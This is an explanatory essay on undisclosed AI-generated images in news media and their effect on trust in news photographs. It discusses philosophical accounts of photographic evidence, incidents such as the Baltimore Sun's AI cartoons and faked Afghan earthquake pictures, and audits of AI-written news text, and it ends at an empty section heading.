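# Undisclosed AI-generated illustrations in journalism and their effect on trust in news pictures

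## What a news photograph vouches for, and what a synthetic illustration is

A synthetic illustration is a picture made wholly or mainly by an image generator (software that makes pictures from a written request) and published with a news item. Some outlets label these pictures as AI-generated. Others don't, either because an editor chose not to or because the editor didn't know the picture was synthetic. A common worry is that unlabeled illustrations lead readers to stop believing news pictures, including real ones. This worry combines several separate claims, all of which depend on an explanation of why people believe news photographs.

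In June 2025, as protesters in Los Angeles clashed with federal immigration agents, the British site The Conversation ran an article on President Trump's use of the National Guard there, with a photograph by Caroline Brehman of the picture agency EPA. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed the same article to 2,870 British adults, some with Brehman's photograph and others with a close match made by OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E. Some readers also saw a line of text under the picture, either Brehman's credit or the words "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)". The researchers prompted DALL·E for a picture "shot on Canon EOS R5" with an 85mm lens, although no camera was used. Without the lines of text, the two pictures look very similar, but only the photograph required someone to be at the protest.

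### Why a photograph counts as evidence

Brehman's camera recorded light that came off the people in front of her. An editor could also telephone Brehman, and an agency and a website put their names to the caption.

The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in 1984 that the light makes photographs "transparent", so that someone who looks at an old family photograph literally sees the dead relatives, much as one sees a star through a telescope. Few philosophers agreed, but his reasoning is useful. If great-grandmother had smiled, the photograph would have shown it, whatever the photographer believed about her mood, whereas a painter who thinks the sitter is frowning will paint a frown. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, a reply to a critic, Walton wrote that transparency requires the causal path from thing to picture to be "appropriately independent of human action".

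Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, drop the claim about seeing but keep the claim that a photograph depends on how things looked. They compare a photograph to a thermometer, which carries information about its room because a warmer room would have produced a higher reading. A photograph carries this kind of information about how things looked, but not about where they are relative to the viewer. The image stays the same when someone carries the photograph across a room, which is why Cohen and Meskin deny that it works like a mirror. They then ask why people trust photographs and not paintings, given that some paintings are accurate too. They answer that a viewer recognizes a photograph by its look and already believes that photographs as a class carry this information. The viewer recognizes an accurate portrait as a painting, and believes that paintings as a class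 are unreliable.

Viewers mistake a generated picture for a photograph because it looks like one. They then give it the trust they give photographs, which is based on how cameras work.

An image generator has no scene in front of it. Engineers train it on huge numbers of existing pictures and their descriptions until it can turn a request into a matching picture, typically by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps. If an editor types "protest in Los Angeles", the output depends on those words and the starting noise, and it would be the same if the real crowd had been half the size. The experiment's picture is a slight exception because the researchers asked for a version of "the original image", so it indirectly kept some of the truth in Brehman's photograph. Blind's *Fred Ritchin On AI*, on a writer who has followed digital photography since the 1980s, lists depth of field,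 grain and natural light as the features of camera images that synthetic pictures imitate.

Digital cameras also compute part of the image, but a photograph still depends on the scene in front of the camera. *The Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014), a study for the foundation behind the World Press Photo contest, explains that each point on a digital sensor registers only red, green or blue, so software has to fill in the other two-thirds of the colour values. Where the four neighbouring readings are 38, 42, 44 and 36, for example, the camera records their average, 40. Campbell concludes that digital photography has no original image, only data that somebody must process. This is a problem for defining a photograph as an untouched original, but less of a problem for the argument that a photograph depends on its scene. If the person photographed had worn a darker coat, the four readings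 would have been lower, and so would their average.

A reader cannot tell from the pixels alone that a photograph shows Los Angeles. Mitchell (1994), in *How to Do Things with Pictures*, borrows an example from the philosopher John G. Bennett in which a postcard shows a sunny beach with a large modern hotel and the words "Diddle Beach". The real Diddle Beach is rocks and a run-down gas station. Neither the picture nor the name would mislead anyone alone, but together they make a claim that can be false, as a sentence can. In a news photograph, the outlet makes that claim by writing the caption or passing it on, and the light the camera recorded only supports it.

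### Where news pictures come from

How much an outlet can vouch for depends on how it got the picture. An editor can ask a staff photographer or commissioned freelance for nearly everything. *How We Spot Altered Pictures* (Goldberg, 2016), an editor's account of practice at National Geographic, says that photographers on assignment must submit raw files, the data straight from the sensor, just as writers provide their notes. In a memo that Photocritic International reproduced, The New York Times reminded freelances that under their contracts they warrant their pictures to be "original and unaltered" unless an editor has approved a photo illustration.

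An outlet with nobody in Los Angeles buys pictures from an agency such as EPA, Getty Images or Agence France-Presse, which supplies the same picture to many clients, and trusts that the picture is genuine. Agencies limit editing to maintain that trust. Getty lets photographers correct red eye or remove dust, but forbids extreme changes of colour or light. Agencies can also issue a "kill order", a notice that stops the distribution of a picture already sent out, which The Conversation described in an article on agency standards. In 2024, several agencies withdrew a family picture of the Princess of Wales and her children because of retouching, without needing proof that AI was involved.

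That picture was an official handout, and handouts come from someone with a stake in the story, such as a palace, police force or press office. Pictures from readers and social media come with whatever account the sender gives. In 2010 National Geographic published a picture from a contributor to its reader community and learned afterwards that it had been doctored. Genuine photographs obtained from others can also mislead. Campbell notes that the BBC and others used Ami Vitale's photographs of women in Guinea-Bissau to illustrate the campaign for schoolgirls whom Boko Haram had captured in Nigeria, so the implied caption was false, as it was at Diddle Beach.

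Stock libraries sell pictures that photographers made in advance, for no particular story. DW Innovation's *The Visual AI Revolution That Isn't Yet*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, cites familiar examples such as the depressed person at a rainy window and the figure in a black hoodie over a glowing keyboard. Hardly anyone takes these for records of an event. Some editors have begun to use generated pictures in their place, arguing that an image made for the story is better than a cliché.

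### Origin, claim and notice

One can ask how any picture published with a news item was made, what the outlet presents it as showing, and what the outlet tells readers about its origin.

A picture is a synthetic illustration if a generator made all or most of it, however it is used. The term therefore covers both illustrative and evidential use. In illustrative use, the picture represents an idea or a type of situation, as a generated picture of a stethoscope might. In evidential use, an editor presents it as a record of a real event, person or place, such as a minister taking a bribe. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), a pre-registered experiment, found that people believed misinformation more when the images were realistic and seemed to give strong evidence for the headline.

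Notice has a strict sense. A picture is undisclosed unless the outlet identifies it as AI-generated where the reader sees it. A caption, credit line or icon will do, and any such visible notice is a label. A policy page elsewhere on the site does not count, and neither does a record or signal inside the file that takes software to read. The editor's state of mind does not come into it. An editor who knows and keeps quiet leaves the reader with the same unmarked picture as an editor whom a stranger has fooled, though the faults are very different and so are the remedies. (European law asks something else again, roughly whether the picture would pass for authentic.)

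Several older kinds of picture sit close by:

| Kind of picture | How it comes about | What the outlet presents it as | Customary notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo illustration | Someone alters or combines photographs | An idea or a comment | A credit such as "photo illustration" |
| Retouched photograph | A camera, then cropping, toning, removal of dust | A record | None, if the changes stay minor |
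| AI-enhanced photograph | A camera, then software that cleans, sharpens or enlarges | A record | Unsettled |
| Drawn cartoon | A human hand | An opinion or a joke | The artist's signature; the style does the rest |
| Hostile fake | Any means, generators included | A record, if the outlet falls for it | None; the maker hides the origin |

The customs in the last column exist, but their limits are imprecise. Campbell approached 95 picture editors, agency staff and forensic specialists and got answers from 45, in 15 countries. They agreed, as did the written codes he collected, that nobody may add content to a news photograph or remove it. None could say where a "minor" adjustment of tone becomes an "excessive" one. AI enhancement makes the custom even harder to apply, because some tools only suppress noise while others invent detail that the sensor never recorded. In 2023 World Press Photo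 ruled out tools that bring new information into the picture. A hostile fake can fall into two categories at once. If a newspaper prints an AI-generated fake as news, it publishes an undisclosed synthetic illustration in evidential use, though the intent to deceive came from someone outside the newspaper.

### Hard cases

Suppose a story about hospital waiting lists runs with an unlabelled, photorealistic image of an anxious woman in a gown. A generator made the image and the editor meant the woman as a type, so this is an undisclosed synthetic illustration in illustrative use. But readers see the headline, not the editor's intention, and the headline determines what the picture represents, as "Diddle Beach" does in Bennett's example. Under "Waiting lists reach record", the woman stands for patients in general, but under "Mother of two waited fourteen months", the same image represents that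 particular mother, and its use becomes evidential.

A stock photograph of a healthy model in a patient's gown might mislead a reader in most of the same ways as an AI-generated picture of a patient. Mitchell argues that it matters little whether a faker assembles a scene before or after the exposure. His example is a 1917 photograph in which two girls had posed paper fairies with hatpins, and which later fooled Arthur Conan Doyle. News custom forbids staging, but newspapers have long allowed it in other sections, and The New York Times let photographers set up pictures of food or shoes without a label. Anyone who thinks that undisclosed AI illustrations do grave harm therefore has to explain why decades of posed stock photography did not. The best answer I can reconstruct from Cohen and Meskin's account is modest.

 

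When a model poses as a patient, readers can still believe that a photograph shows a real person, but learning that the patient was AI-generated undermines that belief.

Stylised pictures with a label are easier to judge. Cosmopolitan's June 2022 cover showed an astronaut on Mars, which the magazine made with the artist Karen X. Cheng using DALL-E 2 and promoted as the first of its kind. It deceived nobody. The Slovak newspaper Dennik N and the American site The Bulwark often illustrate articles with Midjourney, another image generator, and DW Innovation credits both with being open about it. But a reader who never saw the editors' explanation still needs a credit line beside the picture. Readers can tell from the synthwave style of an astronaut picture that it isn't a photograph, but not whether a person drew it.

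Suppose a genuine photograph of a rally is too narrow for the top of a web page, so a designer uses an image generator to extend the square on either side. A camera made most of this picture, so it is not "wholly or mainly" generated. It would still break the Associated Press's 2023 guidance, which barred staff from using generative AI to add or subtract any element of a photograph. The share of generated pixels is a poor guide to the damage, because even a narrow strip of invented crowd misrepresents the turnout, while a strip of invented paving matters little. Newspapers have also altered photographs without AI. *Photographs that lie* describes how an editor at the Asbury Park Press in New Jersey once cut out a man who stood at the centre of a news picture and covered the gap. Such pictures belong with manipulated photographs, although the boundary set by "mainly" will always be imprecise.

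The prison cell is the most difficult of these. Deutsche Welle has a pilot project on turning text, photographs and other data into 3D models of places that no camera can enter. In its example, a journalist locates a secret prison on satellite images, an eyewitness describes a cell, and software helps to build the room. The picture refers to one particular place rather than a type of situation, but unlike a photograph, it was not made by light from the cell. The information came from a witness's memory, and the modelling process had to add a colour for any wall the witness did not mention.

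The picture does not meet Walton's condition, but it may still be worth having. Cohen and Meskin allow that ornithological illustrations serve as evidence for birdwatchers, who know what kind of picture they are looking at. Readers are in a similar position if the caption presents the picture of the cell as a reconstruction from testimony. It would be false to present it as a record of the cell. The label "AI-generated" would not be enough by itself, since readers need to know which features came from the witness and which the software supplied.

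### A norm older than the generators

Editors were arguing about this long before AI. In February 1982, National Geographic's staff used a computer to move the pyramids at Giza closer together so that a horizontal photograph of a camel train in front of them would fit the magazine's vertical cover. They did not tell readers, and the change might have gone unnoticed, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*, if the photographer, Gordon Gahan, had not complained. The Bronx Documentary Center records that the magazine's editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended the change as merely a new point of view, as if the photographer had moved a few feet to one side. But a photographer who had moved would have recorded whatever was visible from the new spot, whereas the computer only rearranged an existing picture. Goldberg, writing in the same magazine 34 years later, said the outcry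 was deserved.

Time's offence was different, because the magazine did disclose that its picture was an illustration. In June 1994, after the former football star O. J. Simpson was arrested for two murders, Time and Newsweek both put his Los Angeles police booking photograph on their covers. Newsweek ran it unaltered. For Time, the artist Matt Mahurin darkened the skin and stubble and blurred the face. Sheila Stainback of the National Association of Black Journalists asked why Simpson had to be darker. In The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For `Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994), a spokeswoman for Time answered that the mug shot was the basis for an illustration and that nobody meant to mislead. An inside page did call the cover an illustration, according to Poynter (2020), but to people at a newsstand it looked like a mug shot. Merrill McLoughlin, co-editor of the rival U.S. News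 & World Report, thought the public would probably have believed the picture if only Time had run it. The alteration was visible because Newsweek's cover was next to it. Time's managing editor apologised to offended readers in the issue of 4 July, according to EBSCO's *Time Magazine Cover Uses Altered O. J. Simpson Photo* (2022).

On 1 May 1994, weeks before the Simpson cover, a committee at New York University proposed an icon to distinguish lens-based pictures from computer-generated ones. Ritchin developed a "not-a-lens" icon that same year, a square around a circle, but according to Visura it met little interest outside the press photographers' association. Captions did improve, however. Poynter (2017) reported that when National Geographic's website ran a composite of the 2017 eclipse over the Teton Range, the editors added a note explaining that it combined two photographs.

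### Trust in a picture, an outlet and photography

"Trust in news pictures" can refer to three attitudes, which can change independently. Visual trust is a reader's willingness to take a news picture as a record of what it appears to show. Trust in an outlet is trust in the people who chose the picture and wrote the caption. Trust in photography is the background belief about photographs as a class that Cohen and Meskin describe. They argue that this belief depends on how people have used the medium, and that with a different history photographs might have had no more standing than paintings. A reader who has lost this belief may still believe a picture because they trust the outlet that ran it. Campbell reports that even a small number of problem pictures can undermine the credibility of photographs overall, but this is a judgement from within the trade, and he did not measure the effect.

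Readers' judgements of a picture and of its outlet do seem to be linked. In the protest experiment, readers who believed the picture was AI-generated rated The Conversation lower and were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for its newsletter, even if they had actually seen Brehman's photograph. Adena and colleagues could randomly assign the pictures but not readers' beliefs about them, so some of that gap may come from people who already distrusted the site and were quicker to suspect a fake.

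Readers can lose trust in a newspaper and still visit it more often. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and showed some of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers' trust in news, including the Süddeutsche, fell by a tenth of a standard deviation, but their daily visits to the paper's digital pages rose by 2.5 per cent.

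## How generated pictures have reached news pages

In Adena and colleagues' experiment, researchers decided which readers would see the generated picture of the protest. In a newsroom, such a picture can arrive in several ways. An editor may make one with an image generator, or a journalist may take one from social media or accept it from a source. Someone may use an editing tool that adds generated content to a genuine photograph, or another outlet may supply a picture with its story. The route matters because it largely determines who knows the picture's origin before publication. An editor who generated the picture can immediately write an honest caption, but one who copied it from a stranger's post can't do so until somebody finds out where it came from.

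### Pictures that editors ordered

On 4 September 2026 The Baltimore Sun ran an AI-generated editorial cartoon about crime in Fells Point, a waterfront neighbourhood, with a likeness of Mayor Brandon Scott among residents. The Daily Cartoonist reported the same day, in *Baltimore Sun Going With A.I. Cartoons* (2026), that the cartoon carried the note "Produced using artificial intelligence tools by The Baltimore Sun editorial staff." The protest that followed was therefore about a picture that the paper had labelled as AI-generated.

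That cartoon was probably not the first. Ten days later, *More About Baltimore Sun's A.I. (Anti-Integrity) Cartoons* (2026), on the same trade site, traced the series back to 14 August, though without certainty about the date, and listed others from 25 and 31 August and 1 and 5 September. *The Baltimore Sun's AI cartoons have drawn a blistering response* (2026), on the comics site Popverse, dates the first cartoon to 25 August. Critics quoted the AI notice only from the cartoon of 4 September, but Popverse describes a credit to "The Baltimore Sun editorial staff" across the series, so the earlier cartoons probably had the same notice. Whether or not they did, cartoonists took about three weeks to react to the series.

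The cartoonist Ted Rall (2026) pointed out in *Grand Theft A.I* that the paper's notice named neither the staff who made the cartoon nor the AI model they used. Readers therefore knew that software had made the picture, but not whose opinion it expressed. Rall thought the model was probably ChatGPT, but he based this on asking several AI models, which is poor evidence.

The missing author matters more for a cartoon than for a picture of a stethoscope. Readers expect a cartoon to be one person's signed view rather than a record of anything, so the label had no false belief about the mayor or Fells Point to correct. This helps explain a phrase in an open letter from the Herb Block Foundation, which is named after a famous newspaper cartoonist. In *Open Letter on AI use in editorial cartooning*, Rogers (2026) accused the paper of trying to pass the image off "as an actual editorial cartoon".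 His complaint was that the image had no satire and was "nothing more than an ad for local neighborhood businesses and storefronts". He can't have meant that the paper hid its use of AI, since it had printed the label.

The Association of American Editorial Cartoonists had written to the paper a few days earlier. In *An Open Letter to the Publisher and Editors of the Baltimore Sun*, its president, Marc Murphy (2026), condemned AI for stealing from artists, misusing the planet's resources and threatening original thought. Rogers also wrote that AI companies train their generators on artists' work without permission or payment. A better caption would not have answered any of these objections, which concern how companies build the generators and who loses work to them.

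Both letters also discussed at length Kevin Kallaugher, who signs his work KAL. The Baltimore Sun had dismissed him in 2025 after 31 years. Kallaugher wrote that the paper had let him go "only to replace me with AI slop", as Shen and Reutter (2026) reported in *A.I. "slops" over into political cartooning at The Baltimore Sun*. The replacement was partial, because the paper went on publishing hand-drawn cartoons from a syndicate, according to Popverse. In June it had run one by Pedro X. Molina about AI.

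In an interview in *Saying No to AI Slop — and The Baltimore Sun* (Varela, 2026), Clay Jones, the board member who proposed the association's letter, said that a once-esteemed paper's use of generated pictures lends the practice legitimacy, and worried that editors elsewhere might ignore their own ethics policies. Murphy and Rogers both wrote that other outlets were already using such pictures, although neither named one.

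Trif Alatzas, the paper's publisher and editor-in-chief, did not answer Shen and Reutter's questions about the cartoons. He came closest to stating a position in February, when he defended the paper's publication of two news stories that an AI tool had written and staff had reviewed. Baltimore Brew (2026), a local news site, printed his defence. Alatzas said the paper would find responsible uses for the technology, learn from its mistakes and "be transparent about our efforts". He admitted an error that the paper should have caught, and said that one reader had welcomed the stories while another "told us to knock it off". Reporters who covered the same beat learned of the stories only afterwards. His promise of transparency would explain the label on the cartoons, but he made it about text.

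The Baltimore Sun published another AI cartoon on 11 September, after both letters. The criticism continued, and in late November the news site Truthdig republished a critique from the media watchdog FAIR under the headline *Baltimore Sun Embarrasses Itself With AI Slop Cartoons* (2026).

Prescott eNews, a much smaller site that covers a city in Arizona, published several AI-generated cartoons of a Republican state lawmaker, Quang Nguyen, that critics called racist. According to The Daily Cartoonist's *Racist AI-Generated Cartoon Targets GOP Lawmaker*, the site credited them to "Promptology Engineering by Terry". People who use image generators will recognise the joke about prompts, the written requests that such software takes, but other readers might think Terry drew the cartoons. Although the credit appears beside the picture, where a label should be, it discloses the use of AI only to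 readers who already suspect it.

The German publisher Axel Springer stopped using AI-generated pictures on its news portal Upday after a single press enquiry. Upday automatically rewrites news from other outlets, and it had illustrated many of the rewritten stories with AI images. The media journalist Lisa Kräher (2026), in *Visuelle Fake-News*, found some of these images misleading and asked the company about them. A spokesman replied that Upday's team was identifying and removing every AI picture and would use no more. When her article appeared on 19 August 2026, many Upday stories already had no picture. Readers who return to a story can't tell from the empty space which picture had been there or what was wrong with it.

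Upday's pictures accompanied news stories, while The Baltimore Sun's accompanied opinion pieces. That may be why one publisher backed down and the other didn't, although neither explained its decision that way. Both publishers knew, or could easily have known, that the pictures were AI-generated.

### Pictures from social media

On 31 August 2025 a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck eastern Afghanistan and killed more than 800 people, most of them in the mountains of Kunar province. British outlets wanted night-time pictures from this remote area, and two were circulating. Both showed wrecked buildings below mountains and a moonlit sky. One also showed small groups of people standing in an orange glow that seemed to come from fires.

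Full Fact's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets* (2025), an investigation by a British fact-checking charity, concluded that AI had very likely made the pictures. Full Fact's staff put them into Google Lens, a free image search, and its "about this image" tab showed that each was "made with Google AI". Google's software had found SynthID, a hidden watermark that the company embeds in the output of its own generators. The watermark alone can't distinguish a picture that AI made from one that AI only edited, so Full Fact also asked Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley. He examined the watermark and thought the pictures were most likely fully generated, but Full Fact still allowed that parts of them might be real.

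Full Fact then contacted the five outlets it had found using the pictures.

| Outlet | Pictures used | Credit given | Response to Full Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MailOnline | Both | X | Removed them; added a note calling them AI-generated |
| Mirror | Both | X | Removed them; added a note that AI had likely created them |
| Daily Express | Both | X | Removed them from one article, with a note; one was still the lead image of its live page on 12 September |
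| The Sun | Both | X | Removed them; no note |
| The Times | One | None | Removed it; no note |

Crediting the pictures to X, a social network with hundreds of millions of users, showed readers where an editor had found them, but not who took them or whether they were photographs at all. MailOnline's correction was more specific, saying that the pictures had come from "an established Afghan news website". Full Fact found that the Afghan broadcaster Shamshad News had posted them on X within hours of the earthquake, but could not establish where Shamshad had got them. A British editor may have trusted a local broadcaster to know its own country. That is reasonable when the broadcaster is reporting from the scene, but not if it has also copied the picture from someone else.

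The Times and The Sun's failure to add notes is a separate fault from the original mistake. Removing a picture without a note protects future readers but leaves earlier ones with a false record. Full Fact published its findings twelve days after the earthquake, when most people who had followed the disaster had presumably seen the pictures and moved on. A note can't reach all of them, but it lets a returning reader, or another journalist who saved the picture, find out what happened.

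The outlets captioned those pictures as scenes of the earthquake, presenting the buildings in them as real. This was evidential use. The earthquake did destroy villages and kill hundreds of people, though, so someone who believed the pictures would have been wrong about what particular streets looked like but roughly right about the disaster.

### A picture from a source

In Oregon in October 2026, a false picture led journalists to get the central fact of a story wrong. Nafisa Fai, a Somali immigrant and a commissioner in Washington County, was running for chair of the county commission. On 10 October she spoke at a community event in Minneapolis in front of an upside-down American flag, a traditional distress signal often used in protest. Somali TV Minnesota recorded and broadcast the event. On 15 October End Wokeness, a large conservative account on X, posted a clip, which spread widely.

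The Oregon Journalism Project, a non-profit newsroom, interviewed Fai the next day. A supporter of her campaign then gave it a different video of the event, in which the flag hung the right way up. On 19 October it published a story headlined *Deepfake of Washington County, Oregon, Candidate Goes Viral Nationwide*, claiming that right-wing accounts were circulating a fake to brand Fai as un-American. After readers wrote in about the conflicting images, the newsroom obtained further pictures, which showed that the flag had been upside down all along. It withdrew the story on 20 October. The newsroom's *Editor's Note, October 20* describes this sequence, including the supporter's role, and expresses regret for the error.

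It is unclear whether AI made the false version. The editor's note doesn't mention AI. A photo caption in The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) calls the supplied picture "manipulated", a word that also covers older methods. In *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. 'Proof'* (2026), the columnist Brad Slager calls it an AI image but doesn't explain how he knows. Ordinary editing software can easily turn a flag over, so it is safest to treat the picture as manipulated and possibly AI-generated.

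The method hardly matters to a newsroom trying to avoid a similar mistake. The journalists had two versions of one event, and the one they believed came from someone with a stake in the election. They could have asked Somali TV Minnesota for its full recording, or asked other people who were in the room. Slager blames partisanship, and thinks the clip's appearance on End Wokeness helped persuade journalists that it was fake. The retraction contains no evidence about motive, but the original story focused on the clip's circulation by right-wing accounts. Who shares a video is weak evidence about whether it's genuine, because partisans also share real footage that suits them.

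Fai won by 745 votes after trailing by about 5,000 on election night (Gibbs, 2026, *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins*). With a margin that small, almost any news story might have affected the result, but there is no evidence that this one did.

### Errors that travel between outlets

Two other outlets repeated the Oregon story. Lookout Eugene-Springfield, a local news site, republished it on 20 October and withdrew it the same day, with its own retraction, *Editor's note* (2026). Axios, a national outlet with a local service in Portland, reported that someone had doctored the video, which was in fact genuine, and it printed the pictures with the flag upright as proof. It later withdrew the report and, according to Slager, explained that it had learned of the pictures from the Oregon Journalism Project. A reader who saw the claim in all three places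 might reasonably have thought that three newsrooms had confirmed it, but all three relied on what one campaign supporter had supplied.

Small newsrooms share stories because they can't send reporters to every event. They can't recheck every shared story either, so they depend on the first outlet to have checked it. When it hasn't, each later publisher makes the claim seem more credible without adding evidence. The Afghan pictures spread in much the same way, when papers with nobody in Kunar took them from a broadcaster that outsiders had reason to trust.

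Professional picture suppliers can pass on the same kind of error. Stock libraries, for example, have sold generated images of the war in Gaza alongside photographs. T. J. Thomson of RMIT University in Melbourne and colleagues interviewed 20 photo editors and people in related jobs at 16 media organisations in Europe, Australia and the United States. Zheng (2024) reported in *Australian media need generative AI policies to help navigate misinformation and disinformation* that some of them said the images they receive don't always come with a record of the editing done to them. They worried that a site could publish an AI image without knowing it. The interviews show that editors see this problem, but not how often it leads to a generated picture being published.

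### Genuine photographs that software redrew

In January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News used an altered picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, in a report on duck hunting. The original photograph showed her in a dress. The broadcast version gave her larger breasts and a bare midriff between a top and a skirt. Purcell noticed the changes and posted the two versions side by side.

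Nine apologised. Its Melbourne news director, Hugh Nailon, said that the graphics department had resized the picture and that "automation by Photoshop" had changed it. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that such changes would have required a person's intervention and approval. The two statements could both be true. Photoshop can fill the space beyond a photograph's edge with generated content, so it could have added a body when a designer stretched a cropped portrait to fit a television graphic. Someone would still have had to accept the result and put it on air. If that is what happened, Photoshop generated the midriff, and the newsroom failed to compare the output with the original.

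Thomson cited the Purcell picture as the kind of incident that clear policies could prevent. A rule would help only if it applied to routine jobs such as resizing. Staff may not think they are using AI for these jobs, and if they don't, they will not label the picture as AI-generated even when a policy requires it.

Olivia Reingold, a reporter at the American news site The Free Press, knowingly used AI on a photograph she posted on X. On 3 November 2026 she attended the election-night event of Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan that evening. The photograph showed a woman's shoes and bag, and Reingold posted it with a list of the designer goods she had spotted in the room, to make the point that his supporters were rich. Several outlets noticed oddities in the picture, and Vanity Fair pointed out that both the bag and the shoes had details that the real designs lack. Reingold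 replied that she had used ChatGPT "to brighten and sharpen" the photograph. She wrote that the woman was real and really wore those items, and added, "The observation holds." The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* mentions no correction by The Free Press, which may have felt it had nothing to correct because Reingold had posted the picture on her own account.

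Reingold's observation may well be accurate, since she was there and saw the woman. But a reader who accepts it is relying on her word, and she posted the picture so that readers could see for themselves.

Ordinary sharpening increases the contrast along edges that the camera recorded. ChatGPT instead generates a new picture based on the old one, filling in blurred areas according to what such objects usually look like. If the bag had been a cheap copy with a slightly wrong clasp, a blurred photograph would have left the clasp unclear. ChatGPT might have replaced it with a convincing Chanel clasp or, as seems to have happened here, with one that belongs to no real bag. The software was most likely to invent the details that could show whether the goods were genuine.

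Both pictures began as photographs, and much of what they showed was real, including Purcell's face and a woman at a party. This makes them borderline examples of synthetic illustration, and it made the changes harder to catch. In each case the person who spotted the problem knew the subject better than the newsroom did.

### Where a label would have helped

A label works when someone at the outlet knows how a picture was made and readers would otherwise guess wrong, as with generated pictures that editors order themselves. Printing "AI-generated" under the cartoon in Prescott would have been easy and would have given readers information instead of a private joke, though it would not have made the cartoon any less racist. A label will not prevent criticism of the decision to use a generator. The Baltimore Sun's label told readers how the picture was made, but cartoonists still objected to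 the use of a generator and the loss of a colleague.

Nobody at the five British outlets appears to have known that the earthquake pictures were AI-generated, so they could not have labelled them as such. An honest caption would have been something like "found on X, photographer unknown", and an editor who had to write that might have checked more carefully before publishing. Adding "AI-generated" would not have made the pictures usable, since a news report cannot use an invented street as a record of a real disaster. The remedy was to check the pictures first. A free search would have flagged them in about a minute, although only because they were made with Google's software, which left a signal that Google's own tool could detect.

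The Oregon newsroom told readers that a genuine video was a deepfake, which was in effect a false label. A rule that outlets must flag AI material would not have prevented this and might have encouraged it, because the journalists believed they were exposing a fake. Labelling other people's pictures requires evidence as good as publishing them does.

Edited photographs fall between these cases. If Reingold had written that ChatGPT had redrawn the image, readers could have disregarded the stitching and still relied on her testimony. The same disclosure under the picture of Purcell would have been absurd. Viewers didn't need a fake midriff in a report about duck hunting, even a disclosed one, so Nine needed to restore the original picture.

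Outsiders exposed nearly all of these pictures: a fact-checker, a media critic, attentive readers, a magazine with fashion expertise and the woman in the photograph. The exception is the Baltimore Sun's cartoon of 4 September, because the paper itself had printed how it was made. Since most exposures depended on outsiders noticing something wrong, the known incidents are a poor sample of what outlets publish. An unlabelled picture of a generic office or an anxious patient shows no real person who could complain and contradicts no footage, and few readers have reason to run an image search on it.

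## How often newsrooms use generated pictures without saying so

Nobody knows what share of news pictures are AI-generated, let alone what share are AI-generated and unlabelled. Several teams have checked large samples of news text for AI writing, but by early December 2026 nobody had published an audit of news pictures on a similar scale. The evidence on pictures comes from a blogger's search, a broadcaster's survey and a few sets of interviews, and it suggests that large outlets seldom pass off generated pictures as photographs of news events. There is much less evidence about generic illustrations, or about small outlets, where the text audits found most of the AI writing.

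### What the text audits counted

The nearest model for a picture audit is a study of newspaper text led from the University of Maryland, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites, kept those with a working RSS feed (a list of new articles that software can read), and downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each about twice a week. They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote it. Pangram flagged about 9 per cent of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 1.7 per cent at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones.

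The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found only seven in which the author disclosed the use of AI. They could find no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers. Two of the others banned its use, so either somebody there broke the rule or the detector was wrong. The summary of the conference version, which Russell and colleagues published in July 2026, still cites an earlier check that found five disclosures in 100 articles.

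Some of the audit's researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so its error rates need checking. In the team's test, Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared. If that rate of 0.1 per cent held for all the newspapers, fewer than 200 of the audit's 17,059 flags would be false alarms. A rival detector, GPTZero, also flagged 392 of 500 articles that Pangram had flagged, so the total depends on the detector, but either one would have found thousands of articles.

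Other audits also found the largest changes at small outlets. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined over 40,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted one as AI-generated only if two of three detectors agreed. The share of AI-generated articles in the opinion pages of local newspapers rose tenfold after ChatGPT's release. *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) classified 15.46 million articles from 3,074 mainstream and misinformation sites and found that less popular sites accounted for most of the increase in AI-generated articles.

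The 9 per cent figure for newspaper articles can't be assumed to hold for pictures, because newsrooms get text and pictures in different ways. A reporter can draft an article with ChatGPT and publish it under a photograph from an agency. Two-fifths of the flagged articles also mixed human and AI writing. Many of these may be a reporter's own work with some AI editing, which is closer to retouching a photograph than to generating an illustration. The share for pictures could well be lower, because many editors who tolerate AI prose would refuse a fake photograph, but it could be higher at a small site that needs a picture for every story and has no budget for them.

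One Maryland finding probably does apply to pictures: AI-generated material can enter a newspaper through outside contributors and sources. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of opinion pieces but only 0.7 per cent of news articles, and most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors. The researchers also found a human-written article containing an AI-generated quotation that a source had probably supplied. Pictures from outside can likewise get past a newsroom's own practices, as those of the Afghan earthquake did.

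### Searches for generated pictures

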